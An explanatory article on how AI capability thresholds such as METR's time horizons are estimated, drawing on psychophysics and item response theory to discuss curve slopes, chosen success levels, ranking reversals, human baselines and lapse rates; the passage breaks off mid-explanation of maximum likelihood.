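# Success thresholds and adaptive testing in the measurement of AI capability

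## What does it mean to measure a capability threshold?

A capability threshold is the hardest level of a task that a test taker still passes at a stated rate, such as half the time. The idea comes from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that relates physical stimuli to perception, where a threshold is the faintest tone or dimmest light a person can detect. Since 2025, a threshold called the time horizon has become a well-known measure of AI progress. METR, a research nonprofit, uses it to report the length of software task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human needs for the task.

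AI time horizons now get attention well beyond specialists. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that the *New York Times* compared the growth of time horizons to Moore's law, and that the chart of this growth helped set off advocacy for slowing AI development. A time horizon is a statistical estimate, not a direct measurement. Researchers choose the tasks, record passes and failures, fit a curve and read a number off it. Hearing tests work the same way, and the steps are easier to see there.

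### A hearing test and its curve

In *Tonal Tinnitus Does Not Interfere with Tone Detection*, Borst and Goedegebure (2025) tested whether people with tinnitus, a ringing with no outside source, have trouble detecting faint tones near the pitch of the ringing, and found no sign that they do. Each participant sat in a soundproof room and pressed a key to report hearing a six-second tone. After a quick search for a rough threshold, the researchers fixed eight sound levels: that threshold, levels 2, 4 and 8 decibels above and below it, and one far too soft for anyone to hear. A run had 90 trials in shuffled order, with 20 at the inaudible level and 10 at each of the others.

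Such a run gives the share of tones detected at each of eight levels. The share is near zero at the softest levels, rises in between, and is near one at the loudest. The researchers fitted a smooth S-shaped curve to these shares. For one participant without tinnitus, listening to a tone of 8.1 kilohertz, the curve had a threshold of 32.8 decibels, a slope of 0.19, a false alarm rate of 0.02 and a lapse rate of 0.003.

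Those four numbers are the parameters of a standard formula. Psychologists call the curve a psychometric function. For an AI system it is more natural to speak of a success curve and to put difficulty on the horizontal axis:

P(success) = guess + (1 − guess − lapse) × F(difficulty)

F is an S-shaped function that falls from 1 on very easy trials to 0 on very hard ones. *Applying the Model-Comparison Approach to Test Specific Research Hypotheses in Psychophysical Research* (Prins and Kingdom, 2018) has loudness on the horizontal axis, so the curve rises from left to right, but the formula is the same. The most common choices for F are the logistic function and the cumulative normal distribution, which have similar, symmetric shapes.

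The threshold determines where the curve falls, so a listener with sharper hearing has the same curve shifted toward softer tones. The slope determines how fast the curve falls. When the slope is steep, a few decibels separate the tones a listener nearly always hears from those they nearly always miss, while a shallow slope spreads that change over a wide range.

The guess rate is the floor of the curve, the probability of success on trials far too hard for the test taker. In a yes-or-no hearing test, it is the false alarm rate, the share of inaudible trials on which the person reports a tone. In a multiple-choice test with four options, it is 25%. The lapse rate is the gap between the curve's ceiling and 100%. It is the probability of failure on trials far too easy for the test taker, through inattention or pressing the wrong key. The factor in brackets scales F to fit between the floor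 and the ceiling, so a guess rate of 0.25 and a lapse rate of 0.02 give a curve that runs from 98% down to 25%.

Prins and Kingdom describe the guess and lapse rates as nuisance parameters because neither one characterises the sense under study, but both change what the word "threshold" refers to. Wichmann and Hill, in *The psychometric function I*, take the threshold to be the point where F alone reaches one half. In a test with two options, where guessing scores 50%, that point corresponds to roughly 75% correct. In the hearing example, the F that Borst and Goedegebure used has its threshold parameter where F reaches 63%. With the fitted values, the formula shows that this participant detected the 32.8-decibel level about 64% of the time. The 50% point on the same curve lies near 31.9 decibels.

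A gap of one decibel is harmless here, but it shows why a threshold needs a stated success level. The definition that carries over best to AI is the difficulty at which the whole curve, including its floor and ceiling, crosses that level. *New approaches to the single-interval adjustment matrix yes-no task* (Shepherd and Hautus, 2024) similarly defines the absolute threshold as the smallest amount of a stimulus that a person can detect under a chosen performance criterion. Shepherd and Hautus pooled 27 listeners' detections of a very short tone and set the threshold at 19.82 decibels, where the curve crossed their 50% criterion.

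To fit the curve, researchers usually choose the parameter values that make the observed hits and misses most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. The usual version makes two assumptions, which Prins and Kingdom call independence and stability. Under these assumptions, the chance of a "yes" depends only on the stimulus, not on the person's earlier answers or how long the session has lasted, so ten trials at one level behave like ten tosses of the same coin. But Schütt, Harmeling and colleagues (2016), in *Painfree and accurate Bayesian estimation of psychometric functions for (potentially) overdispersed data*, point out that fatigue and drifting attention make results vary more than coin tosses would. Statisticians call this overdispersion, and ignoring it makes the threshold look more certain than it is.

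### From tones to tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, using a suite of 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. One task that takes just under an hour is to write a Python script that converts data files from one format to another, after working out the conversion rules from examples. One eight-hour task is to write custom graphics-processor code that speeds up a trading simulator thirtyfold.

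Human completion time takes the place of loudness. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts at the tasks, totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of its successful times. This average works on ratios, so successful attempts of 30 minutes and two hours give a length of one hour. Researchers estimated the lengths of the 21 tasks that had no human timings.

Each AI system then attempted each task about eight times, and every run counted as a pass or a failure. Some tasks produce a graded score, and for those Kwa and colleagues set a pass mark meant to represent human performance. The last step was a logistic curve, fitted separately for each AI system:

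log-odds of success = slope × log₂(h / t)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the time horizon. The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero, so the chance of success is 50%. Each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds by the slope. (METR's published formula uses natural logarithms of t and h instead, so its slope has to be multiplied by 0.693 to match this one.) For an AI system with a horizon of one hour and a slope of 0.6, the fitted chance of success is 65% on half-hour tasks and 35% on two-hour tasks.

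This is the four-parameter curve with a logistic F, task length on a logarithmic scale, and the guess and lapse rates both fixed at zero. A guess rate of zero is wrong for some of the shortest tasks, which are multiple-choice questions with a 25% chance of guessing correctly. Kwa and colleagues report that this affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early language models from OpenAI. Fixing the lapse rate at zero is a stronger assumption, because current AI systems occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy.

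On the original suite, the 50% horizon was 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in 2025. Across all the AI systems tested, the horizon doubled roughly every seven months. The same curve gives horizons at other success levels, and METR routinely publishes one at 80%.

An hour on this scale measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the AI system works on it. When the system succeeds, it typically finishes several times faster than a human, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The scale also depends on which people were timed. In a small side experiment on problems from their own code repository, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AI systems' results fitted the contractors' times better, so an hour on the scale seems closest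 to an hour of work by a capable newcomer.

A horizon of x hours also does not mean "as good as a person given x hours". Kwa and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to their human testers, who were paid for up to eight hours per task, and got a horizon of only about an hour and a half. They consider that figure artificially low because the pay scheme rewarded people for giving up early on hard tasks and some testers lacked the right expertise. For similar reasons, they excluded failed attempts when estimating task lengths, which probably made some long tasks look shorter than they are.

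### The Time Horizon 1.1 suite

Most of the 2026 analyses use a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, which METR (2026) released in January. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but only five of those 31 have human timings, and the lengths of the rest are estimates. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of tasks in the whole suite have lengths based on expert judgement. The longest tasks take about 30 hours, but METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite.

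METR says it typically runs each task eight times, though on its public results page it describes launching six runs. Every AI system faces essentially the whole suite. This is a fixed design, like the hearing test, in which the eight levels did not change once the run had begun. An adaptive procedure would use the results so far to choose the next task.

The 228 tasks fall into 79 families of similar tasks. One family, for instance, consists of building crossword puzzles of different sizes. An AI system that can build one crossword can probably build another, so a large family would count for too much if each of its tasks had full weight. METR therefore gives each task a weight of one divided by the square root of the size of its family. A task that is the only one in its family has a weight of 1. In a family of twenty, the largest size in the suite, each task has a weight of about 0.22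 and the family counts for about 4.5 tasks. The square root is a compromise between weighting all tasks equally and weighting all families equally, and the theory does not require this particular choice.

The uncertainty intervals come from a hierarchical bootstrap. It draws 79 task families at random from the 79 in the suite, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It draws tasks within each family and runs within each task in the same way, then fits the curve to the resampled data and records the horizon. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the horizons form the interval. For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic system from late 2025, METR reported a 50% horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. The old suite had given 289 minutes, with an interval from 110 to 1,268. The added long tasks narrowed the interval considerably, but its upper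 end is still more than four times its lower end.

### Item response theory

The time horizon also borrows from educational testing, where examiners face an awkward problem: exam questions have no decibel scale. Item response theory deals with this by estimating the test takers' abilities and the questions' difficulties together, from the table of right and wrong answers. An "item" is a single question or task. The simplest version, the one-parameter logistic or Rasch model, is

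log-odds of success = ability − difficulty

A test taker whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing it. The two-parameter logistic model gives each item a slope of its own, which testers call its discrimination:

log-odds of success = discrimination × (ability − difficulty)

An item with high discrimination sharply separates test takers just above its difficulty from those just below. Test takers pass or fail an item with low discrimination, perhaps a badly worded question, almost regardless of their ability. A three-parameter version adds a guess rate for each item.

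Abilities on such a scale can rank test takers and predict their answers, but the units have no meaning outside the test. Kwa and colleagues solved this by defining a task's difficulty as the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it. Ability then becomes the logarithm of the time horizon, so the result can be given in minutes or hours. They also fitted one slope per AI system instead of one per task, which leaves far fewer numbers to estimate when there are many tasks and few AI systems. With this approach, one AI system's horizon no longer depends on how others performed, as it can when difficulties are estimated from all test takers' answers.

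Nguyen and Fithian use a variant in which all AI systems share a single slope. This is the Rasch model with each task's difficulty determined by how long it takes humans. With or without a shared slope, the model gives two tasks of the same length the same difficulty, so it cannot represent a one-hour task that is unusually hard for AI systems.

### Levels and items

A tester can play a 30-decibel tone repeatedly. Each trial presents exactly the same stimulus, so more trials give a more precise estimate of how often the listener hears it. Results can still vary between tests. When Borst and Goedegebure compared two runs of the same person at the same pitch, the thresholds differed significantly in 10 of 72 cases. This variation comes from the listener or the position of the headphones, since the tone itself does not change.

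An AI system can be excellent at one task that takes people about an hour, such as a data-conversion script, and hopeless at another, such as a security puzzle. Running the script task eight times shows how reliably the system handles that script, but much less about one-hour tasks in general. Nguyen and Fithian therefore define the success curve's height at a given task length as the average chance of success over all the tasks of that length that might have been drawn. The time horizon is the length at which this average equals the chosen success level.

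An average of 50% can therefore describe two very different AI systems. One has an even chance of passing every task, while the other always passes half of the tasks and always fails the rest. METR says the systems it measures fall somewhere in between, and gives GPT-5 as an example. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it passed every run on about a third of the tasks, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the remainder. If each run had had an even chance of passing, eight runs on one task would all have had the same result less than 1% of the time.

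The pattern holds across the whole data set. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if the runs were independent and the fitted probabilities correct, all the runs of one AI system on one task should agree about 60% of the time. They agreed 83% of the time. Much of what decides success is evidently specific to the pairing of AI system and task, and the task's length does not capture it.

The horizontal axis is also less certain. Testers can calibrate a tone with a sound meter, but they have to estimate a task's length from a handful of people. METR calculates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of the task's true length.

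The precision of a threshold estimate is usually measured by its standard error, which is roughly how far the estimate would typically land from the true value if one repeated the whole test with fresh trials. Fisher information describes how much one can expect to learn from a trial, on average, about an unknown quantity such as the threshold. A tone that the listener is sure to hear provides almost no information about the threshold, because the answer is known in advance. Information from independent trials adds up, and more information means a smaller standard error. By fixing difficulty in advance, Kwa and colleagues gave up item response theory's tools for working out the information in each task, though they suggest that later versions could bring these tools back to design cheaper tests.

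Adding up trials works only if they are independent. For example, an AI system might always pass half of all tasks of a given length and always fail the others. If a tester runs it eight times on each of ten such tasks, the 80 results amount to only ten independent observations, because the first run on each task determines the other seven. The standard error of the success rate is about 16 percentage points, compared with about 6 for 80 independent results. The tester could reduce it by adding new tasks, but not by running the same ten again.

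Changing the tasks can shift an AI system's time horizon in a way that changing the test tones would not shift a person's hearing threshold. When METR switched to its 1.1 task suite, the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes and GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes, mostly because of the new tasks and chance variation between runs. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its results, often a factor of two in either direction. Much of that error is common to all AI systems, because tasks that happen to be easy for their length raise every system's horizon. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the growth rate more than the horizon of any single system.

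## How does the chosen success level change the measured capability?

An AI system with a 50% time horizon of four hours could have an 80% horizon of almost an hour and a half, or of only twenty minutes. It depends on the slope of its success curve. Setting the log-odds in METR's formula to ln(p / (1 − p)) and solving for the task length gives the horizon at any success level p:

horizon at p = 50% horizon × 2^(−ln(p / (1 − p)) / slope)

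At a success level of 50%, the logarithm is zero and the formula returns the 50% horizon. At 80%, the odds are four to one, and their natural logarithm is 1.39. If the slope is 0.6, which is typical of METR's data, the exponent is −1.39/0.6, or −2.3, so the 80% horizon is 2^−2.3, or about a fifth, of the 50% horizon. At 99%, the logarithm is 4.6 and the exponent is −7.7, so the horizon is about a two-hundredth of the 50% horizon. Success levels below 50% give horizons longer than the 50% horizon. The table applies the formula to a 50% horizon of four hours.

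| Slope | 20% horizon | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 44 hours | 22 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 seconds |
| 0.6 | 20 hours | 48 minutes | 19 minutes | 71 seconds |
| 0.9 | 12 hours | 83 minutes | 44 minutes | 7 minutes |

The values in the far columns depend heavily on the logistic shape, and another family of curves with the same 50% point could give quite different ones. The formula also assumes that every doubling of task length adds the same difficulty, but Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI systems barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes.

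### When rankings reverse

Suppose system A has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.9, and system B has a 50% horizon of 6 hours and a slope of 0.4. B is ahead at 50%, but at 80% A's horizon is about 1.4 hours and B's is about half an hour. The curves cross at 2.9 hours, where both systems succeed about 60% of the time. A is more reliable on shorter tasks and B on longer ones, so A ranks first at success levels above about 60% and B ranks first below that.

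Any two logistic curves with different slopes cross exactly once. The ranking of two AI systems with such curves therefore reverses at some success level, though often at one nobody would use, such as 99.9%.

METR's results from late 2025 contain a reversal at a level people do use. When METR tested Claude Opus 4.5, it got the longest 50% horizon it had published until then. But according to *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon*, which carries METR's announcement, the 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, against 32 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The table sets these two beside METR's figures for o3 and GPT-5, which tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, posted when GPT-5 came out. (Kwa and colleagues' 50% horizon for o3 is somewhat longer.)

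| AI system | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | about 168 minutes | 32 minutes | 5.2 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 10.7 | 0.41 |

The slopes follow from the ratios, except for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose 50% horizon follows from its slope and 80% horizon. A five-minute difference at the 80% level is too small to rank two systems, but it shows that a two-hour lead at 50% had disappeared by 80%.

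The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* concludes that the system's strength is mainly on longer tasks. A reader commenting on *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, suspected instead that Opus 4.5 did surprisingly badly on some tasks well below its horizon. Either would flatten the curve. A straight line in log-odds has only two parameters, so unexpected failures on ten-minute tasks can tilt it and raise the fitted success rate on ten-hour tasks, where there is little data to constrain it. A system can therefore end up with a longer 50% horizon by failing more short tasks, which is an undesirable property for a headline number.

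### Growth at different levels

If all AI systems had the same slope, the 80% horizon would always be the same fraction of the 50% horizon, and horizons at every success level would grow at the same rate. METR relies on something close to this. It says the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar, and it therefore expects a similar trend at higher success levels that it cannot measure.

Data up to late 2025 roughly support the claim about 50% and 80%. In the discussion under *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a critic listed the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon for a dozen OpenAI systems, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The ratios ranged from 3.5 to 6.8 with no obvious trend. Two systems from other companies had higher ratios, 7.1 for Grok 4 and 8.5 for a version of DeepSeek R1. The essay's author replied that a regression on METR's slopes showed OpenAI's curves getting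 flatter over time (p ≈ 0.04), but conceded that the trend across all companies became statistically significant only once Opus 4.5 was included.

Even a slight flattening of the slope makes the horizon grow more slowly at higher success levels. Suppose the 50% horizon doubles twice in a year while the slope drifts from 0.6 to 0.5. The 80% horizon starts the year 2.3 halvings below the 50% horizon and ends it 2.8 halvings below, so it gains only about one and a half doublings. The 99% horizon starts 7.7 halvings below and ends 9.2 below, so it gains less than half a doubling. The doubling times are therefore 6 months at the 50% level, about 8 months at 80%, and more than two years at 99%. Because 6 and 8 months look similar on a noisy chart, the similarity that METR observed is weak evidence about the 99% horizon.

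The change in slope between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 was visible without statistical analysis, as the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon rose by 8%. Commenters on *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post about the speed-up in METR's trend, noticed that the two horizons were no longer rising at the same rate and called this a big break in the trend. One of them wondered what could cause it, since the tasks an AI system passes half the time had until then tended to become tasks its successors pass reliably. The change may have been partly due to chance, because the estimate of Opus 4.5's 50% horizon had a wide range of uncertainty.

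### Shallow and unknown slopes

A horizon becomes less meaningful as the slope approaches zero. METR encountered this problem when it looked beyond its own software tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, uses scores published by others to estimate horizons on nine existing benchmarks, including mathematics contests, science questions, competitive programming and operating a computer through its screen.

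METR fitted a slope as well as a horizon for benchmarks with scores on single tasks, or at least on easy, medium and hard groups of tasks. It left a benchmark out of the main analysis if more than half of the AI systems on it had slopes below 0.25. At that slope, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28, which METR considered too weak a link between length and difficulty.

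The video benchmark Video-MME illustrates the problem the rule is meant to prevent. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of the questions about videos under two minutes and 67.4% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR extrapolates that its success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. Treating the two groups as 1-minute and 45-minute videos gives a slope of about 0.14, a 50% horizon of about 27 hours of video, and an 80% horizon of less than two minutes. Neither horizon usefully describes a system that does a little worse on long videos than on short ones. METR adds that video length is a poor stand-in for human time, since a person can skip around in a video without watching all of it.

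Many benchmarks publish only a total score, which isn't enough to determine both a horizon and a slope. For these benchmarks, METR assumed a slope of 0.6, its average on the original software suite, and searched for the horizon that would produce the observed score. The assumed slope matters little when the score is near 50%, because the horizon is then close to the length of a medium-length task whatever the slope. When the score is far from 50%, the estimated horizon depends heavily on the assumed slope. For example, if every task on a benchmark takes people half an hour and an AI system passes 90% of them, its 50% horizon is about 6 hours with a slope of 0.6, under 2 hours with a slope of 1.2, and 80 hours with a slope of 0.3.

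METR checked the shortcut on benchmarks where it could also do the full calculation. On its own software suite, total scores alone gave horizons within a factor of two of the original ones and usually within 25%, as expected, since the average slope there is 0.6. The shortcut did worse on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems with a much steeper true slope. It gave OpenAI's high-scoring o4-mini a far longer horizon than the full calculation did, and so exaggerated the growth rate. The problem on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, was that the slope shrank as AI systems got better at the benchmark, until the best systems did hardly any worse on the long questions than on the short ones.

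Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, found still shallower slopes in a study of ordinary work. They selected tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of job tasks, keeping those on which GPT-4 estimated that AI could save at least 10% of the time. They collected 12,078 concrete examples of 6,648 such tasks and had five AI systems, out of a pool of 41, answer each example in at most 700 words. People with experience of the job estimated how long the task would take a person and rated each answer from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more, meaning that a manager could use the answer without edits, counted as a success.

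The AI systems succeeded 60% of the time. A tenfold increase in task length lowered the log-odds of success by only 0.27 (0.08 per doubling), or about 7 percentage points around the average. When Mertens and colleagues analysed the software data of Kwa and colleagues, the drop was 1.08 per tenfold increase, or about 0.33 per doubling. This is lower than the usual 0.6, presumably because a single curve for AI systems of very different ability is flatter than the curve of any one of them. METR's exclusion rule would have excluded the whole labor-market data set.

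Mertens and colleagues tested several explanations for why the curve is so flat. Kwa and colleagues' suite includes tasks of a few seconds, which O\*NET lacks, but dropping the shortest tasks from that suite changed its slope only from 1.08 to 0.99. Errors in the time estimates would also flatten the curve, but a typical error would have to be more than fivefold to account for the gap. With few exceptions, separate curves for each AI system were no steeper. Mertens and colleagues think the most likely reason is the kind of work, since software tasks mostly have one right outcome and much office work does not. The study's design may also contribute. Every example had to fit into a single prompt with all the necessary information, which removes much of the file-handling and back-and-forth that make long projects hard. Disagreement among raters about what a manager would accept also pulls all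 success rates toward the middle.

With a slope this shallow, the measured horizon depends heavily on the chosen success level. The 50% horizon is more than 100,000 times the 80% horizon. If task lengths are in minutes, the curve fitted to all 41 systems crosses 50% at about 100 hours and 80% at under three seconds. For the best systems alone, Mertens and colleagues report an 80% horizon that never exceeded about five minutes.

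Mertens and colleagues also found that the horizon doubled every 2.7 months, faster than in most of METR's estimates, but they warn against reading much into that figure. Between spring 2024 and late summer 2025, the best systems' success rate on tasks of an hour and a half rose from about 60% to 70%, a gain of 0.44 in log-odds. Dividing that gain by a slope of 0.08 log-odds per doubling of task length gives more than five doublings in 15 months. With a slope of 0.6, the same gain would be three quarters of a doubling, and the doubling time would be 20 months. When the curve is nearly flat, a small rise in success rates therefore produces a very short doubling time, even if almost no additional work is automated. This is why they prefer to report how success rates change at a given task length.

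### Reasons for each success level

The main reason to use the 50% success level is precision. It is the only level at which the conversion formula does not involve the slope, so an error in the slope has the least effect there. If the slope could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7, the 80% horizon could be from 1/7 to 1/4 of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon from 1/580 to 1/95. Runs with an even chance of success also provide the most information about where the threshold lies, so fewer runs are needed.

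This advantage disappears when the suite runs out of hard tasks. METR estimates a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally, because the suite has too few long tasks with measured human times. Analysis choices also matter more here. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a fitting error lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20% and those of earlier systems by less. With a slope of 0.6, a system with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of about two and a half hours, and the suite has many more tasks of that length with measured human times. For strong AI systems, the 80% horizon may therefore be better supported than the 50% horizon, even though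 it depends on the slope.

New tasks can restore the balance for a while. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used a harder set and estimated 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public systems. The 80% horizon corresponding to 27 hours would be about five and a half hours with a slope of 0.6, but under two and a half hours with a slope of 0.4.

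People who want to use an AI system usually care about higher success levels. A commenter on *METR time horizons now 10x year* wrote that users need a high chance of success when they cannot easily check the result, when failure is expensive, or when the attempt itself is expensive, as in moving a large ship. Suppose a person gives a task to an AI system, checks the result, and redoes the task by hand if the result is bad. This saves time on average if the chance of success is greater than the checking time divided by the time the task would take by hand. For a one-hour task, the success rate must exceed 10% if checking takes six minutes and 83% if it takes 50 minutes. It must be higher still if the check misses some failures and they do damage.

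The 80% level is a compromise between what users would like to know and what a tester can practically measure. METR says it does not publish a 99% horizon because this would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and because a few broken tasks could distort the result. A system with a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6 has a 99% horizon of 71 seconds, and realistic software tasks that a professional finishes that quickly are hard to write and time. An 80% success rate is also an average over tasks, so it guarantees nothing about the particular kind of task a user has in mind.

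Assessing risks can require success levels below 50%. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* points out that for some tasks, such as making scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero would be transformative and a higher rate would add little. A low success rate is also enough for someone who uses an AI system to look for a way into a computer network and can retry without penalty. With ten independent attempts, a success rate of 6.7% per attempt gives an even chance of at least one success. At a slope of 0.6, the 6.7% horizon is 21 times the 50% horizon, so a system with a 50% horizon of four hours has a 6.7% horizon of 84 hours.

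That figure is too high in practice, because repeated runs on one task mostly end the same way. The attacker also has to recognise a success. A high success level is the relevant one when a single failed attempt would expose the attacker, or when a customer cannot check the work. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it judged the risk from further development over the next six months to be low, partly on the basis of an aggressive extrapolation of its time horizon. Extrapolating the 50% horizon leaves a safety margin for dangers that require sustained reliability, but a much smaller one for dangers where one success in ten tries is enough.

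### Using the human curve as the standard

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes replacing the fixed success level with a human baseline, so that the horizon is the task length at which the AI system's success curve crosses the human one. Up to that length, the AI system is more reliable than people. People also fail more often as tasks get longer. Based on the curve fitted to METR's human testers, they would succeed on only about 3% of month-long tasks, so it seems odd to require 50% from an AI system before calling it human-level.

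Setting the log-odds of the two curves equal gives the crossing point:

crossing = AI horizon × (AI horizon / human horizon)^(human slope / (AI slope − human slope))

The human testers had a 50% horizon of 98 minutes, and their success curve had a slope of 0.38. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and a slope of nearly 0.57, so the two curves cross at a task length of roughly four and a half hours. Horizons measured by this crossing point doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

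Much of that difference arises because the success level falls as the crossing moves to longer tasks. The crossing always lies on the human curve, which declines with task length. An AI system with a crossing at one minute has to match people at a length where they succeed 92% of the time. People succeed 36% of the time at GPT-5's crossing and about 31% of the time at GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's, which is at 440 minutes. The measure thus compares an early system's horizon at a high success level with a later system's horizon at a low one, so part of the measured growth comes from the lower standard.

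The larger problem is that the exponent depends on the difference between the two slopes. As the AI system's slope approaches the human slope, this difference goes to zero and the crossing time grows without limit. Opus 4.5 has a slope of 0.40, which makes the exponent 19. The essay reports a crossing at 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years, while the rounded figures given here produce 240 billion minutes. With a slope of 0.42, the crossing would be at about 16 years, and with 0.45, at about ten weeks. No one can measure a slope precisely enough to tell these cases apart. At 444 billion minutes, the formula also predicts that both people and the AI system would succeed only about once in 200,000 attempts.

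The essay's author also warns against taking the 444 billion figure literally, and shows that it depends heavily on METR's human testers, who were poorly motivated. Their curve puts success on 16-hour tasks at 22%. If better-motivated people had managed 50%, which is plausible, the human slope would be shallower and the crossing for Opus 4.5 would move to 35.9 minutes, just below the 39.4 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Opus 4.5 would then be worse than people on tasks longer than about 36 minutes, rather than better at every practical length.

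Before the Opus 4.5 result came out, the author compared two growth curves for the new measure. A hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date, fitted far better than an exponential, with a weight of 0.99 against 0.01. For the ordinary 50% horizon, the exponential fitted slightly better. Under the hyperbola, AI systems would overtake the testers at all task lengths in September 2026, or in late December if people could complete 50% of 16-hour tasks. But any measure with a shrinking difference in the denominator will look hyperbolic as that difference closes, even if AI systems improve at a steady pace. Comparing AI systems with people is still worthwhile, but the comparison would be more stable if it used the success rates of both at a few fixed task lengths, with people who have a good reason to finish.

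### Success at a fixed task length

One can also fix the task length and report the success rate, which involves no extrapolation if the tester has tasks of that length.

The two ways of reporting can give opposite impressions of how competing AI systems compare. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes two software engineers who work with AI. One checks the code every few hours and wants as few errors as possible in each stretch. The other wants to hand over ever longer tasks at a tolerable error rate, and task length has no upper limit. The first engineer's measure cannot exceed 100%, so a cheap AI system will eventually serve that engineer almost as well as the most expensive one.

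Suppose a cheap system has a horizon of 8 hours and a leading one has a horizon of 32 hours, both with a slope of 0.6. They succeed on one-hour tasks 86% and 95% of the time. If the cheap system's horizon then doubles three times and the leader's doubles five times, the leader's horizon goes from 4 times as long as the cheap system's to 16 times as long, while the gap on one-hour tasks shrinks from 9 percentage points to 2. Someone worried about dangerous capabilities spreading to cheap systems and someone worried about a few companies pulling ahead could both cite the same data.

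OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, reports AI agents' success rates on the company's own research work by task length. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures. On tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, agents succeeded without human help 23% of the time in March and 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. The kind of task mattered at least as much as the length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves AI systems to users.

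The two bands are one doubling apart, so the difference in log-odds between them gives a rough slope of 0.69 per doubling in March and 0.46 in October. With each band placed at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, the 50% horizon grew from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, a rate of one doubling every five months. The 80% horizon grew only from 13 to 16 minutes, a rate of one doubling in about a year and a half.

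The choice of success level matters to a dispute that the report set off. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons from internal company data with extrapolations of METR's trend, all at the 80% level. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, and OpenAI's had grown far more slowly than the extrapolations predict. The success level alone can't explain such large gaps, and real research is surely messier than METR's tasks. But it might explain the slow growth, since in the two bands above, growth is slow at 80% and brisk at 50% because the curve became flatter. The 80% figures also lie far outside the range of two to eight hours that they come from. Naam takes up the objection that some of the work may have been impossible for anyone, in which case the true curve might never reach 80%.

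## How do the curve's shape and failures on easy tasks move the estimate?

METR's standard curve fixes the lapse rate (the chance of failing a task however easy it is) at zero, so an AI system's occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the whole curve. Psychologists had found the same problem long before in experiments where observers sometimes missed an easy stimulus because they blinked.

### The cost of a blink

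Wichmann and Hill give an example in which a single trial out of 300 almost halves the slope of the fitted curve. An observer tries to detect a visual stimulus in a test with two possible answers, with 50 trials at each of six intensities. With one trial left, the observer has got all 49 trials at the highest intensity right, and the fitted curve has a slope of 1.045, measured as the rise in F per unit of intensity at the threshold. The observer then blinks on the last trial and guesses wrong. With the lapse rate fixed at zero, the new curve has a slope of 0.560.

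The cause is the way maximum likelihood scores a curve. It adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the curve gave to what actually happened:

log-likelihood = sum of ln(p) over the successes + sum of ln(1 − p) over the failures

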